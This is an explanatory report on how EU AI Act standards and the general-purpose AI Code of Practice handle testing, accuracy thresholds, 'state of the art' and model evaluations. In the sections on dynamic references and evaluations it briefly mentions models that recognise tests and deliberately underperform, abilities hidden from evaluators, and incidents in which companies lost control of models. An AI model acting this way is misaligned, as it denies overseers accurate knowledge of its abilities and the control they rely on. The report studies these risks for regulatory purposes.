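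The Commission rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules bar members with conflicts of interest, so they would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and JTC 21 would lose those companies' technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does not justify keeping their names secret. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

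### James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

The complaint relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court also referred to the Commission's duty to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

The European Commission accepts that duty and has tightened its checks since the judgment, partly to avoid legal challenges. The tighter checks may have contributed to the delay, because the Commission has more reason to reject weak drafts if it can be held responsible for the result.

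Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, most of them on toys, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. EN 18286 was cited in October 2026, so the same principle should apply to it, and anyone should be able to request it from the Commission. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still offers it as a paid download.

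Access to drafts is more contentious. The Commission says the judgment covers only cited standards, so it creates no public interest in disclosing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It argues that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so it must refuse access unless some other overriding public interest applies. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, read the judgment differently, pointing out in a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

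Under Anjinho's reading, a future court could order disclosure. The practical argument for disclosure is that the experts have already made the important choices, such as how large a difference between groups of applicants is acceptable, by the time a standard becomes part of EU law. People outside JTC 21 can object during the public enquiry, but they cannot see which alternatives the experts rejected or who argued against them.

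The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In the decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work before approving it and is trying to involve more of civil society. But she made several suggestions for greater openness, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made public two days later. The suggestions bind neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC. If the Commission acts soon, the suggestions could still affect most of the AI Act's standards, because JTC 21 has not finished writing them.

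## How far can a standard fix the way an AI system is tested?

A standard can prescribe how a provider plans, runs and records a test of its AI system, but seldom what score is good enough, because that depends on what the system is for and which errors people will accept. The testing standards that JTC 21 is still drafting will probably leave the provider to set the passing score in most cases.

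### What the Commission asked for

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), accuracy means a system's ability to do its intended task. "Statistical accuracy", the share of answers that are correct, is only one possible measure of this. Under Article 15(4), robustness is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. For systems that keep learning after release, it includes limiting feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data and reinforce the bias.

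The Commission asked for more detail on accuracy than on robustness. Standards on accuracy must require providers to select and declare their metrics, measure them reliably and take account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. "Where justified", they should also give tools and metrics for measuring particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". On robustness, the Commission asked only that standards cover everything in Article 15(4).

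All the standards must, where applicable, include methods for verification, validation and testing, with "objectively verifiable criteria". Verification checks the product itself, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. The Commission accepts that drafters cannot consider every purpose, so they must at least offer a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had advised the drafters in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls for requirements that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", and says that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. But the JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It sees their main task as ensuring that the ones a provider chooses are demonstrably appropriate.

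The JRC takes a similar approach to other requirements. Standards on robustness should define the conditions under which providers test their systems. Standards on risk management should require providers to show through tests that their safeguards work. Tests of human oversight may have to involve people. The firm that sells the CV-sorting program, for example, might have to check whether recruiters notice a bad ranking and overrule it.

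### Process, method and threshold

A standard can fix three different things about a test:

- The process is how the provider chooses and documents the test. A standard might require the recruitment firm to choose its measures of error in light of the risks it has identified, and to write down its reasons.
- The method is how the firm runs and analyses the test. A standard might require at least 2,000 applications that the firm did not use for training, with a separate error rate for each age group.
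- The threshold is the score that passes. A standard might forbid the program to reject more than 5% of suitable applicants.

The toy standard, with its small cylinder, fixes both method and threshold, so the manufacturer has nothing left to choose.

JTC 21's drafts on accuracy and robustness are at an early stage. In February 2026 one draft covered both subjects, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, shows that by July that draft's number belonged to a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate project on accuracy, begun on 4 August 2026, and DIN opened one on robustness the same day.

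The accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance but will not be "specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. That makes a fixed threshold unlikely, since the same text has to serve recruitment software and surgical robots. Other drafts are narrower, and their published descriptions mention methods and metrics but no pass marks:

| Draft | What it is meant to provide |
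|---|---|
| prEN 18228, risk management | Ways to decide whether a set of safeguards achieves an acceptable level of risk |
| prEN 18283, bias | Measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and models |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct the data are |
| prEN 18281, computer vision | Evaluation methods for systems that analyse images |
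| ISO/IEC 23282, language | Rules for selecting, running and interpreting tests of language systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, neural networks | Statistical methods for assessing robustness |

### Outputs that vary between runs

Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, whereas a toy part has the same size each time an inspector measures it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random seed (the number from which the software derives its random choices), the hardware and the software versions. The result may then be repeatable in the laboratory but differ from what users get, because the live service runs on many machines under changing loads and its provider keeps updating the model.

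One proposal is that standards should stop requiring identical outputs and instead require stable measurements. The tester would first measure a baseline with all conditions fixed, then vary them in a controlled way and report how much the results change.

Suppose the recruitment firm tests its program on the same applications 20 times, with different random seeds and slightly reworded CVs, and the share of suitable applicants it rejects ranges from 4% to 7%. If the standard only sets a limit of 5%, it is unclear whether the program passes. The standard would also have to specify whether the limit applies to the average or the worst run.

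### Robustness in two medical systems

Results also depend on the data and the setting. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a robustness test is meaningless until the tester decides which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. They compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images.

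One network recognised kidney cancer in images of tissue. The researchers attacked it by making small, calculated changes to the images, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each, and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. The other network's developers trained it to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States to see whether it still worked for a different population. Both studies compared the network's AUROC before and after the change. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

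The two tests reveal different weaknesses, so a standard that prescribed only one would leave some weaknesses undetected. But the comparison doesn't prove that each network needs only the test its developers chose. Hospitals replace scanners and treat varied patients whatever disease they are looking for, so the cancer network should also be able to handle unfamiliar images. A general standard could require every provider to test against both deliberate attacks and natural variation, or justify leaving one out, but it could not list the changes that matter for every product.

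Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for standards to be both general and sensitive to context, as the JRC wants. They propose several layers. A general standard would define terms and principles, and a further standard for each field would list the disturbances systems in that field are likely to encounter. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions to it.

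The repository would be quicker to update than a standard. But new methods in it would be for information only, so a provider that used one would gain no presumption of conformity until a cited standard included it.

### Accuracy in melanoma detection

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two moles in every thousand are melanomas, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, but misses every melanoma. The paper identifies four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score to accept. Each choice is partly technical and partly a judgement about which harms matter most.

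The first two choices can reverse a result. Suppose that 100 people in a test have melanoma. Program A finds 95 of them and raises 222 false alarms, while program B finds 60 and raises 40 false alarms. A common metric, the F1 score, combines the share of cancers found (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Program A has an F1 score of about 0.46 and program B has one of 0.60. A standard that required at least 0.5 would approve program B, which misses 40 cancers, and reject program A, which misses five. Someone might defend that outcome, because false alarms cause anxiety and take up specialists' time, but a reader of the standard could not tell from the 0.5 threshold whether anyone had chosen to make that trade-off.

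Melanoma can look different in different populations, so the images used to test a melanoma app should reflect the people who will use it. A developer can balance the test set by sex and by ethnicity separately and still have too few Black women in it to notice that the app fails them. Putting some photographs of a patient in the training set and others in the test set can also make the app look better than it would be on new patients.

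The acceptable score depends on the app's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app that replaces dermatologist check-ups should outperform dermatologists. A lower score may be enough for an app that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work, and that harmonised standards will probably support procedural compliance but leave the hard choices to providers and, eventually, to the authorities.

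This objection is convincing against a single threshold for all high-risk systems, but less so against a threshold for one narrow use. Once a standard specifies that a cancer-detection app replaces specialist check-ups for high-risk patients, for example, experts could agree on a minimum share of cancers the app must find. Choosing that number would still involve a value judgement, but so does setting legal limits on pollution, which public authorities do regularly.

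The harder problem is who should set the threshold. The European Ombudsman observed that the standards bodies would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices". If JTC 21 set the threshold, its experts would decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer, in meetings that the public cannot follow.

### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) gives the Commission the separate task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks or what form they would take.

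A shared benchmark fixes both the test method and the test data. Tamponi and colleagues give RobustBench and WILDS as existing examples. RobustBench compares how well models resist deliberate attacks, and WILDS measures how they cope with data that differ from their training data. However, benchmarks can go out of date within months, and the Act does not specify who should maintain them.

Article 15(2) concerns the technical side of measurement, so it doesn't settle what score is appropriate. It also doesn't give benchmarks any special legal effect. If the Commission encouraged a benchmark for CV-sorting programs, a good result would be useful evidence, but it would create a presumption of conformity only if a cited standard or common specifications incorporated the benchmark.

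### How many test cases are enough?

Even where experts agree on a threshold, a standard also needs a rule about how much evidence is enough. Suppose that a standard required CV-sorting programs to make the right decision in 88% of cases, and the firm's program scored 90% on 400 test applications. Those 400 are only a sample, and another 400 would give a slightly different score. The usual approximate formula for the uncertainty is:

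95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of cases. If the firm repeated the test on many samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the program's true success rate. For a score of 90% on 400 cases, the interval runs from about 87.1% to 92.9%. Because this interval includes values below the 88% threshold, the program has not clearly met it. With the same score on 2,000 cases, the interval runs from about 88.7% to 91.3%, so the program has clearly met the threshold.

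A standard can prescribe a minimum number of cases. It could also require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold, which would take about 865 cases for a program that scores 90%. The rule should also apply to groups. If only 100 of the 2,000 applications come from people over 60, and the program scores 90% on those, the confidence interval for that group runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. A firm could therefore pass comfortably overall and still know little about how its program treats older applicants.

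No sample size can guarantee that the test cases resemble real use. The formula is valid only if the firm drew them at random from the applications the program will process. If all 2,000 came from software companies and a hospital then uses the program to hire nurses, the interval is narrow but describes the wrong task. Testing 20,000 applications from software companies would narrow it further without measuring how well the program handles nurses' applications. A standard can require the firm to document where its cases came from, compare them with the intended use and measure again after the sale, but someone still has to judge whether the cases are similar enough to real use.

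### Do process standards certify paperwork?

Bisconti and Galisai defend general standards that concentrate on process, evidence and families of methods. Without such standards, each provider would invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would have to learn a new kind of file for each one. The standards also let an inspector trace each hazard to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test, and see where a test is missing.

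Such standards can also cover very different products. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, but the same record-keeping suits both. Standards for particular sectors could then add thresholds, such as the minimum share of sick patients that a diagnostic tool must detect.

The audit trail and wide coverage are benefits, but comparability depends more on shared methods than on shared processes. If two recruitment firms follow the same process but choose different measures of error, and both document good reasons, an inspector can compare their reasoning but not their results. The drafts on computer vision and language are therefore especially useful, because each can fix methods for one type of system.

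The main objection is that a process standard certifies paperwork. A provider could choose an undemanding test, explain the choice at length, and pass. Annex IV of the Act already requires providers to list their metrics, justify them, and report accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people, so a standard that only repeated those duties would add little.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out a process of this kind in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess software that recognises emotions in faces for an interactive art installation. Their reconstruction of the original model chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time. Accuracy had been the main figure in the documentation, but further tests showed that the model's confidence, the probability it assigned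 to its chosen answer, was only about 27%, where the lowest possible figure with four options is 25%. The researchers concluded that the model was not dependable, which its accuracy alone would not have shown.

The researchers then built an improved model with more data and better labels. It scored 68.19%, above the minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%, but it scored only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers recorded this as a known limitation, explaining that they could not find more training data for that age group and that older people were not the installation's main audience. They judged that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but added that this limitation would have to be solved before the system was put to other uses.

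This case involved one small system assessed by its own developers, and the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Still, the case supports both sides. The catalogue's questions about fairness led the researchers to label their data by age, which exposed the weakness, but the same process then allowed the system to pass with the weakness documented.

The objection matters most for biometric systems, including emotion recognition, because applying harmonised standards lets their providers avoid an outside assessment. If the accuracy standard specified only a process, a provider could choose its own threshold, document a poor result for older people and still approve its own system. An authority that disagreed might then have to overcome a presumption of conformity.

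The Commission's request partly remedies this by requiring each standard to state in an annex which legal requirements it does not cover. The annex to the accuracy standard could make clear that the standard governs how providers choose and measure a level of accuracy, but not whether that level is appropriate. The presumption of conformity would then not cover the score itself.

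## What does "state of the art" mean, and who decides?

For high-risk AI systems, "state of the art" means roughly what engineers already accept as good practice. In the Code, it means the forefront of research, which goes beyond what companies normally do. Each provider judges for itself where that forefront lies, and the AI Office can disagree, but neither the Act nor the Code sets out how to decide who is right.

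### Two senses of one phrase

Article 8 of the Act requires high-risk systems to meet the essential requirements, taking into account their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In its June 2025 request for standards, the European Commission defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that reflects the "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and that people accept as good practice. It need not include the latest research if that is still experimental. The definition comes from product safety. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has a very similar one.

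Suppose a university group publishes a new test for age bias a month before the recruitment firm launches its CV-sorting program. The firm does not have to use the test, because nobody has yet confirmed that it works. If auditors adopt the test and get consistent results for several years, it will become part of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the firm will need a good reason to leave it out.

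The Code expects more of systemic-risk models. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, defines three terms:

- Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
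- An appropriate measure is one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something more innovative.

Best practice is therefore the lowest level, followed by the state of the art and then more innovative methods. A method at any of these levels can be appropriate, but the Code's preamble adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code expressly requires at least the state of the art for some work, such as elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities so that a test does not understate them.

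Best practice would be a weak requirement on its own, because it depends on what the regulated companies accept. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If those companies all accepted a cheap and unreliable test as the best available, it would be best practice. They could also be sincerely wrong about what works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited.

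Read literally, the Code's definition of the state of the art excludes a leading method once every provider accepts it as the best, because it is then best practice. This holds even if nobody has invented anything better, so companies could never catch up. However, the Code also requires its text to be interpreted in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A method that everyone uses should therefore be enough if nothing better exists.

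### Which sense applies to Article 55?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". It omits Article 8's qualifier "generally acknowledged", which suggests that legislators wanted to require more here. A stricter reading also makes practical sense because methods for testing the newest models are themselves new. A provider that waited for settled findings would test this year's model with tools made for much weaker ones. However, the word "standardised" in the same sentence of Article 55 points towards established methods.

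The meaning of "state of the art" matters most for companies that have not signed the Code, because the Code's glossary does not bind them. Such a company could argue that Article 55 requires only established methods, but that argument would be weak if the company had ignored a better method that was public and affordable.

### The three levels in German law

German law has distinguished similar levels for decades. The Federal Constitutional Court described three of them in 1978, in a decision about the Kalkar nuclear reactor.

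| Level in German law | What it requires | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Methods that most practitioners accept and that have worked in practice | The "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 8 |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | The most advanced methods that are feasible, even if most practitioners do not use them yet | The Code's state of the art, if a method must be feasible |
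| State of science and technology | Every precaution that the latest science shows to be necessary, feasible or not | The Code's state of the art, if research findings are enough |

The higher the level, the more an authority has to judge for itself. An authority applying the recognised rules of technology only needs to find out what most practitioners think. Under the *Stand der Technik*, it must take a position in disputes between engineers, and under the state of science and technology, it must also take a position in disputes between scientists. German nuclear law uses the strictest level, so a reactor gets no licence if a precaution is scientifically necessary but nobody can yet build it.

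The terms are easy to confuse because Article 8 of the AI Act uses "state of the art", the name of the middle German level, for something close to the lowest. The Code's definition is clearly above the lowest level, but its phrase "research, governance, and technology" could fit either of the other two. Suppose researchers have shown on small models that a new test finds hidden abilities, but nobody can yet run it on a full-size model. At the middle level, a provider would not have to use the test. At the strictest level, the provider could not release the model if researchers had shown that the test was necessary.

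### Dynamic references

"State of the art" is a dynamic reference, meaning legal wording whose content changes with the outside world without amendment to the text. The Act's computation threshold, by contrast, is a published number that stays the same until the Commission changes it. Under Article 51(3), which appears in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when the threshold needs to change to reflect the state of the art.

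With a dynamic reference, legislators don't have to redraft the rules each time the technology changes. If researchers discover in March that some models recognise tests and deliberately underperform, a provider that evaluates a model in September may have to check for this, without any change to the Act or the Code. The German court likewise accepted the open wording of nuclear law because it lets protection keep up with knowledge.

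A provider cannot be sure in advance what the law requires. Suppose a company finishes its virus evaluation on 1 June and plans to release the model on 1 July. On 15 June, a university publishes a better method. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so starting again with the new method would delay the release. The Code does not specify how soon a new method becomes the state of the art, and the company may not find out whether its original evaluation was good enough until the AI Office questions it.

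Record-keeping gives signatories some protection, because they must be able to justify their choice of a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method if the AI Office asks. A company that recorded in June why it did not repeat the evaluation has a better defence than one that never noticed the new method. However, the AI Office does not have to accept the company's justification.

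### A proposal to let experts decide

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose a procedure for settling such disagreements. Their memo was published jointly by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They argue that providers alone cannot determine the state of the art, because it goes beyond what providers accept, and that scholars, civil society and independent experts must also be able to make and challenge claims about it. A provider can still advance the state of the art, but its evidence has to convince others, for instance through independent replication.

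The memo proposes three criteria, which it derives from earlier EU law:

- Availability: providers can technically adopt the measure now, so it is not just an aspiration.
- Proportionality: the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. If the risk is high or uncertain, a more demanding measure can be justified even at greater cost.
- Verifiability: people other than the provider can check the claims, using documented methods and, for tests, reproducible results.

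The availability criterion places the memo near the middle German level, because a provider need not use a method that nobody can yet apply. But under the Code, the provider must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The procedure would begin with monitoring to find areas where current methods are weak or missing. Anyone could then develop a better method and send the evidence to the AI Office, which would assess the method against the criteria and announce any change. Where necessary, the AI Office would get help with the assessment from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the rules for general-purpose models.

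In a summary of the memo, The Future Society (2026) recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to judge whether a measure is effective, set up secure channels for submitting evidence, and regularly consult existing expert networks. It also recommends that the Panel give opinions on disputed claims. The AI Office would record the results in a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

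Under this proposal, experts would supply and test the evidence, but the AI Office would still make the official assessment. This division of labour is sensible because regulators sometimes have to settle a debate, and researchers have no agreed way to do that. The AI Office's view would not be final, because a provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice.

### A method that only one company can afford

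Suppose a large company invents a new elicitation method that gives the model weeks of computing time and uses a second model to guide it through planning laboratory work with viruses. The model completes 40% of the tasks with ordinary elicitation and 65% with the new method. The evaluation costs €20 million, which no competitor can afford. Does the method set the state of the art for everyone?

The method probably meets the availability criterion. The company has shown that it works, and a high price is not a technical obstacle. The method would probably fail the criterion if it depended on software that the company refused to share. The memo allows partial disclosure where full publication would create a security risk, but competitors would still need enough detail to adopt the method.

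Proportionality is harder to judge. A gain of 25 percentage points is large and the possible harm is severe, so there is a good case for a demanding test. But €20 million might be a small expense for the company that invented the method and ruinous for a start-up. If the AI Office considered each company's budget, it might let a poorer company run a weaker evaluation on an equally dangerous model. If it considered only the richest company's budget, poorer companies might have to leave the EU market.

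The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the people who might realistically misuse it. A novice working alone could not spend €20 million on this, but a hostile government could. The effort required therefore depends partly on the threat, not only on what the richest company does. The Code also requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art techniques.

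An outside team would also need about €20 million to verify the claim in full. It could instead repeat a random 5% of the tasks for about €1 million, if the cost is proportional to the number of tasks. If the company refused even that, the method would fail the verifiability criterion. The company could keep using it, but the AI Office would have little basis for requiring others to use it.

The best solution may be to require competitors to take account of the finding without requiring them to use the method. If ordinary elicitation missed 25 percentage points of ability in one model, a competitor with a similar model should treat its own score as a probable underestimate and add a safety margin before deciding that the risk is acceptable. The Code already requires a margin for uncertainty when a provider argues that a new model is as safe as an earlier one. If a competitor found a way to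 reach 65% for €500,000, that would count as an advance in the state of the art under the Code's preamble, because it would achieve an equal result more efficiently.

### Legal certainty, burden and large companies

A register would make the law more predictable, but some uncertainty would remain. If the AI Office added a method on 15 June, a company about to release a model would still need to know whether it had to start its evaluation again. The AI Office could give each entry a starting date, for example six months after it is added, with exceptions for urgent risks. A register could also encourage companies to do only what it lists, so the AI Office would have to update it often.

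Keeping up with the state of the art also costs money, because someone has to read new research, rebuild tests and repeat evaluations. The Code is meant to limit this cost by making the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk and by letting small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. But simpler reporting is easier to justify than weaker testing, because a model's danger does not depend on the size of its provider.

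Large companies can bear these costs more easily, and they also develop some of the methods. A company could raise its competitors' costs by persuading the AI Office that its own expensive method is the new state of the art. Few small companies are probably affected now, since training a systemic-risk model is itself expensive. More could be affected if the computation threshold stays where it is. The Code's chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

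Relying on best practice alone would not solve this problem, because it would give the largest companies even more influence over what providers accept. The proposal to involve outside experts would at least let smaller companies object that a method is too expensive for what it achieves.

Another objection is that expertise cannot settle every dispute. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused to do a task in an evaluation of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. A model that completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30 would score 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. OpenAI's choice is cautious, but it still depends on a judgement that underestimating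 a model's abilities is worse than overestimating them.

Better methods, such as testing a version of the model that does not refuse, can reduce this problem, but they cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable before a release. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which providers make such value judgements, and require them to explain what they decided at each one. Providers would still make their own decisions, but the AI Office could compare companies. The list would complement the register, which could record the best available test but not how much risk the public should accept.

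### What the official bodies have done so far

The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discusses how to apply the Code. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI Rules* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories have joined. Members can comment on draft guidance, discuss new research and hear from outsiders. The Taskforce meets at least once a year and publishes short summaries.

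At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the Taskforce discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This helps in interpreting the Code, but it does not identify a state-of-the-art evaluation. The Taskforce is also better placed to find out what providers accept, which is how the Code defines best practice, than to judge which practices go beyond it. Only signatories can be members, and the European Commission's list of signatories does not include Meta.

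In July 2026, the AI Office consulted a wider group about who should carry out evaluations, discussing a proposed scoring system for external evaluators with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, presents the resulting report as the AI Office's current view, which may change as the field develops. In January 2027, the AI Office will hold a workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites written proposals, which the AI Office will combine into a document for discussion. This resembles the evidence-sharing step in Eder and colleagues' procedure, but covers only one topic.

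The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code about who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It combines legal analysis with best practice from other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. "Best practice" has its everyday meaning here, since the Code's definition covers only what providers of systemic-risk models accept. Practices from other industries work well for questions of management, which companies in many fields have faced, but those industries have no established method for finding out whether a language model is hiding its abilities.

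The Scientific Panel could help with such technical questions, but the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026. They have contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies lost control of models. On 23 November, the Panel was still defining the scope of its first work on evaluations and on particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

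These steps have produced guidance on how to read the Code and on who is qualified to evaluate a model, but apparently no official list of state-of-the-art evaluation methods. In November 2026, The Future Society and other organisations complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rely on providers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter, which calls on the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Uuk also co-wrote the memo.

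## What model evaluations does the Code require?

The Code requires a provider to evaluate each systemic-risk model before release for at least four kinds of large-scale harm, and normally to let outside experts test it too. The Code is fairly specific about who does this work, how much time they need and what the provider must write down, but the provider chooses the tests and decides what result is safe enough.

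### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The AI Office chose 13 experts to write the Code, partly because they had no financial interests in the field. They led four working groups, three of which produced the Safety and Security Chapter. The AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired those three. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of the member states.

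The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The last, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), records 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts had five weeks to turn the first draft into the second, and warned that they might not yet have dealt with some unchanged passages. The Act's deadline for the final version was 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

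About 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's list of September 2026 is slightly shorter:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |
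| Signed only the Safety and Security Chapter | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

Many of the 21 full signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, so the Safety and Security Chapter would not affect them yet. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that companies had a choice, although those that don't sign can expect closer scrutiny.

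### The dropped performance indicators

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, by the same 13 experts, contained key performance indicators, some of them numerical targets. Those for model evaluation included:

- 75% of the evaluations that a company cites as evidence show high validity
- other people have reproduced 50% of the evaluations for the most serious risks
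- 100% of evaluations report how uncertain their results are
- for the most serious risks, the engineering hours spent on elicitation reach 75% of those spent on the company's largest project outside safety

The experts called these indicators preliminary and removed them all in the third draft. They told readers not to expect the indicators to return, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the change as a move from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that some of the indicators in the copyright part moved into the text of the measures.

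The argument for indicators was that companies would know what to aim for and the AI Office would know what to check. It is easier to dispute whether elicitation is "state-of-the-art" than to dispute a count of engineering hours.

The argument against these targets was that companies could meet them without improving their evaluations. The experts themselves had warned about circumvention and reliance on proxies. If six of a company's ten evaluations are valid, it can add six trivial but valid ones and reach the 75% target, with 12 out of 16, without learning anything. The target for hours rewarded effort, so it penalised companies whose tools did the same work faster.

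The experts were right to drop those two targets, but the target on uncertainty would have taken little effort to meet and been hard to game. The final Code mentions statistical significance only as an example of how a company may show that a result is sound. A company could therefore report a score without a margin of error and still argue that it followed the Code.

### The dispute over external evaluation

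The second draft required a company to bring in outside assessors before release if it could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the necessary expertise or information. If the company searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own tests and explain why.

Companies wanted external assessment to be voluntary. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that Recital 114 of the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It adds that there are few qualified assessors and no established way to judge their work, so compulsory assessment would use scarce resources for an uncertain benefit. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from a blog run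 by the technology trade association CCIA, claims that legislators explicitly rejected mandatory external assessment when negotiating the Act, and warns that a code stricter than the law would put signatories at a disadvantage. According to the experts, providers also feared that outside assessment would become a system of official approval before release.

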